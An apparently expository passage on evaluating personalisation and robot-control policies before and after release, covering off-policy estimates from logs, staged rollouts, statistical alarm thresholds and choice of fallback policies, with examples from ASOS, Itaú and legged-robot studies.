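Before releasing a policy, a firm can estimate its value from logged decisions. *DISCO* (2024) describes a system that chooses discounts for customers of the online fashion retailer ASOS. Its developers evaluated it on logs and then ran a randomised live test, in which its predictions were about as accurate as before. The system raised revenue by 1.12% and revenue minus costs by 1.23% compared with randomly allocating the same mix of discounts.

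Such estimates are less reliable for repeated decisions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the weight on a sequence of 20 actions is 2²⁰, or about a million. A few customers can then determine the estimate. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues) compared 33 estimation methods in eight simulated environments and found that none was clearly best. Long sequences and large differences between the two policies were among the main sources of error.

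Teams can also use logs to judge whether personalisation is worth the effort. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú, uses results from old randomised tests to compare policies before launch. In the paper's simulations, adaptive policies helped when customers responded differently to the same offer, but added little when a single offer was best for everyone.

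They then ran the policies in a simulator with the same response rates as the original data. They call this a best case that doesn't represent covariate shift or drift. A good score on home-market logs is therefore a reason to try a policy abroad on a small scale, but not to release it to everyone.

Learned models of robots can also make a failing policy look successful. When Dai and colleagues trained their model on data from only one policy, it predicted that the robot would walk steadily under another policy, but in the full simulator the robot collapsed immediately. Collecting data with many different policies reduced this error.

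### Small releases and alarms

A staged release limits the harm from a bad policy. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a fantasy sports company that first personalised only part of its catalogue, for more than six million users. The company began expanding the system after a randomised test showed a significant improvement.

The first stage has to be large enough to reveal a problem. If customers' spending has a standard deviation of $5, the retailer needs about 1,570 customers in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a $0.50 difference. With 100 customers a day in each group, that takes 16 days.

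After release, the retailer can compare each day's average earnings with the policy's predictions. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 30 days. Requiring a shortfall of three standard errors reduces false alarms to about one every two years. But if earnings permanently fall by one standard error of the daily average, this stricter test has only a 2% chance of detecting the drop on any given day.

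Averaging over 16 days makes the same fall equal to four standard errors. The test then has an 84% chance of detecting the fall within a full 16-day period, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm each year. These figures assume that daily errors are independent and normally distributed, which would not hold during holiday sales.

Published systems offer less evidence on alarms than on personalisation. The fantasy sports developers list detecting sudden changes as future work. Han and colleagues' comparison of old and local results comes close to an alarm, but they don't report how often it would wrongly reject useful old data.

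RMA's estimates could serve as an alarm for robots. When Kumar and colleagues' robot stepped onto oil, at least two of the eight numbers in its estimate changed visibly and stayed different while the floor was slippery. Li and colleagues' estimate of body mass could reveal an unexpected load in the same way. They measured how accurate their estimates were, but not how often an alarm based on them would go off by mistake.

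An alarm also has to track the right outcome. In the discount example, the click rate is the same in both markets, so an alarm based on clicks would never sound. The retailer would have to monitor repeat purchases too.

### What to switch to

When a monitoring alarm goes off, a retailer can send everyone the same offer or allocate offers at random within a budget. ASOS's control group received randomly allocated discounts within a budget, so the company had already tested a possible fallback at scale.

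Choosing a fallback for a robot is harder, because a simple controller isn't necessarily safe. Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with the manufacturer's controller, which plans movements using a physical model. RMA crossed uneven foam in every trial, but the manufacturer's controller failed on it. A robot that switched from RMA to that controller after detecting soft ground could therefore have fallen.

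Engineers should test a fallback under the conditions that would trigger it. The kneeling gait that Dai and colleagues rejected might be a good candidate because it kept the simulated robot stable across a wide range of loads and floors, but they didn't test it as a fallback.
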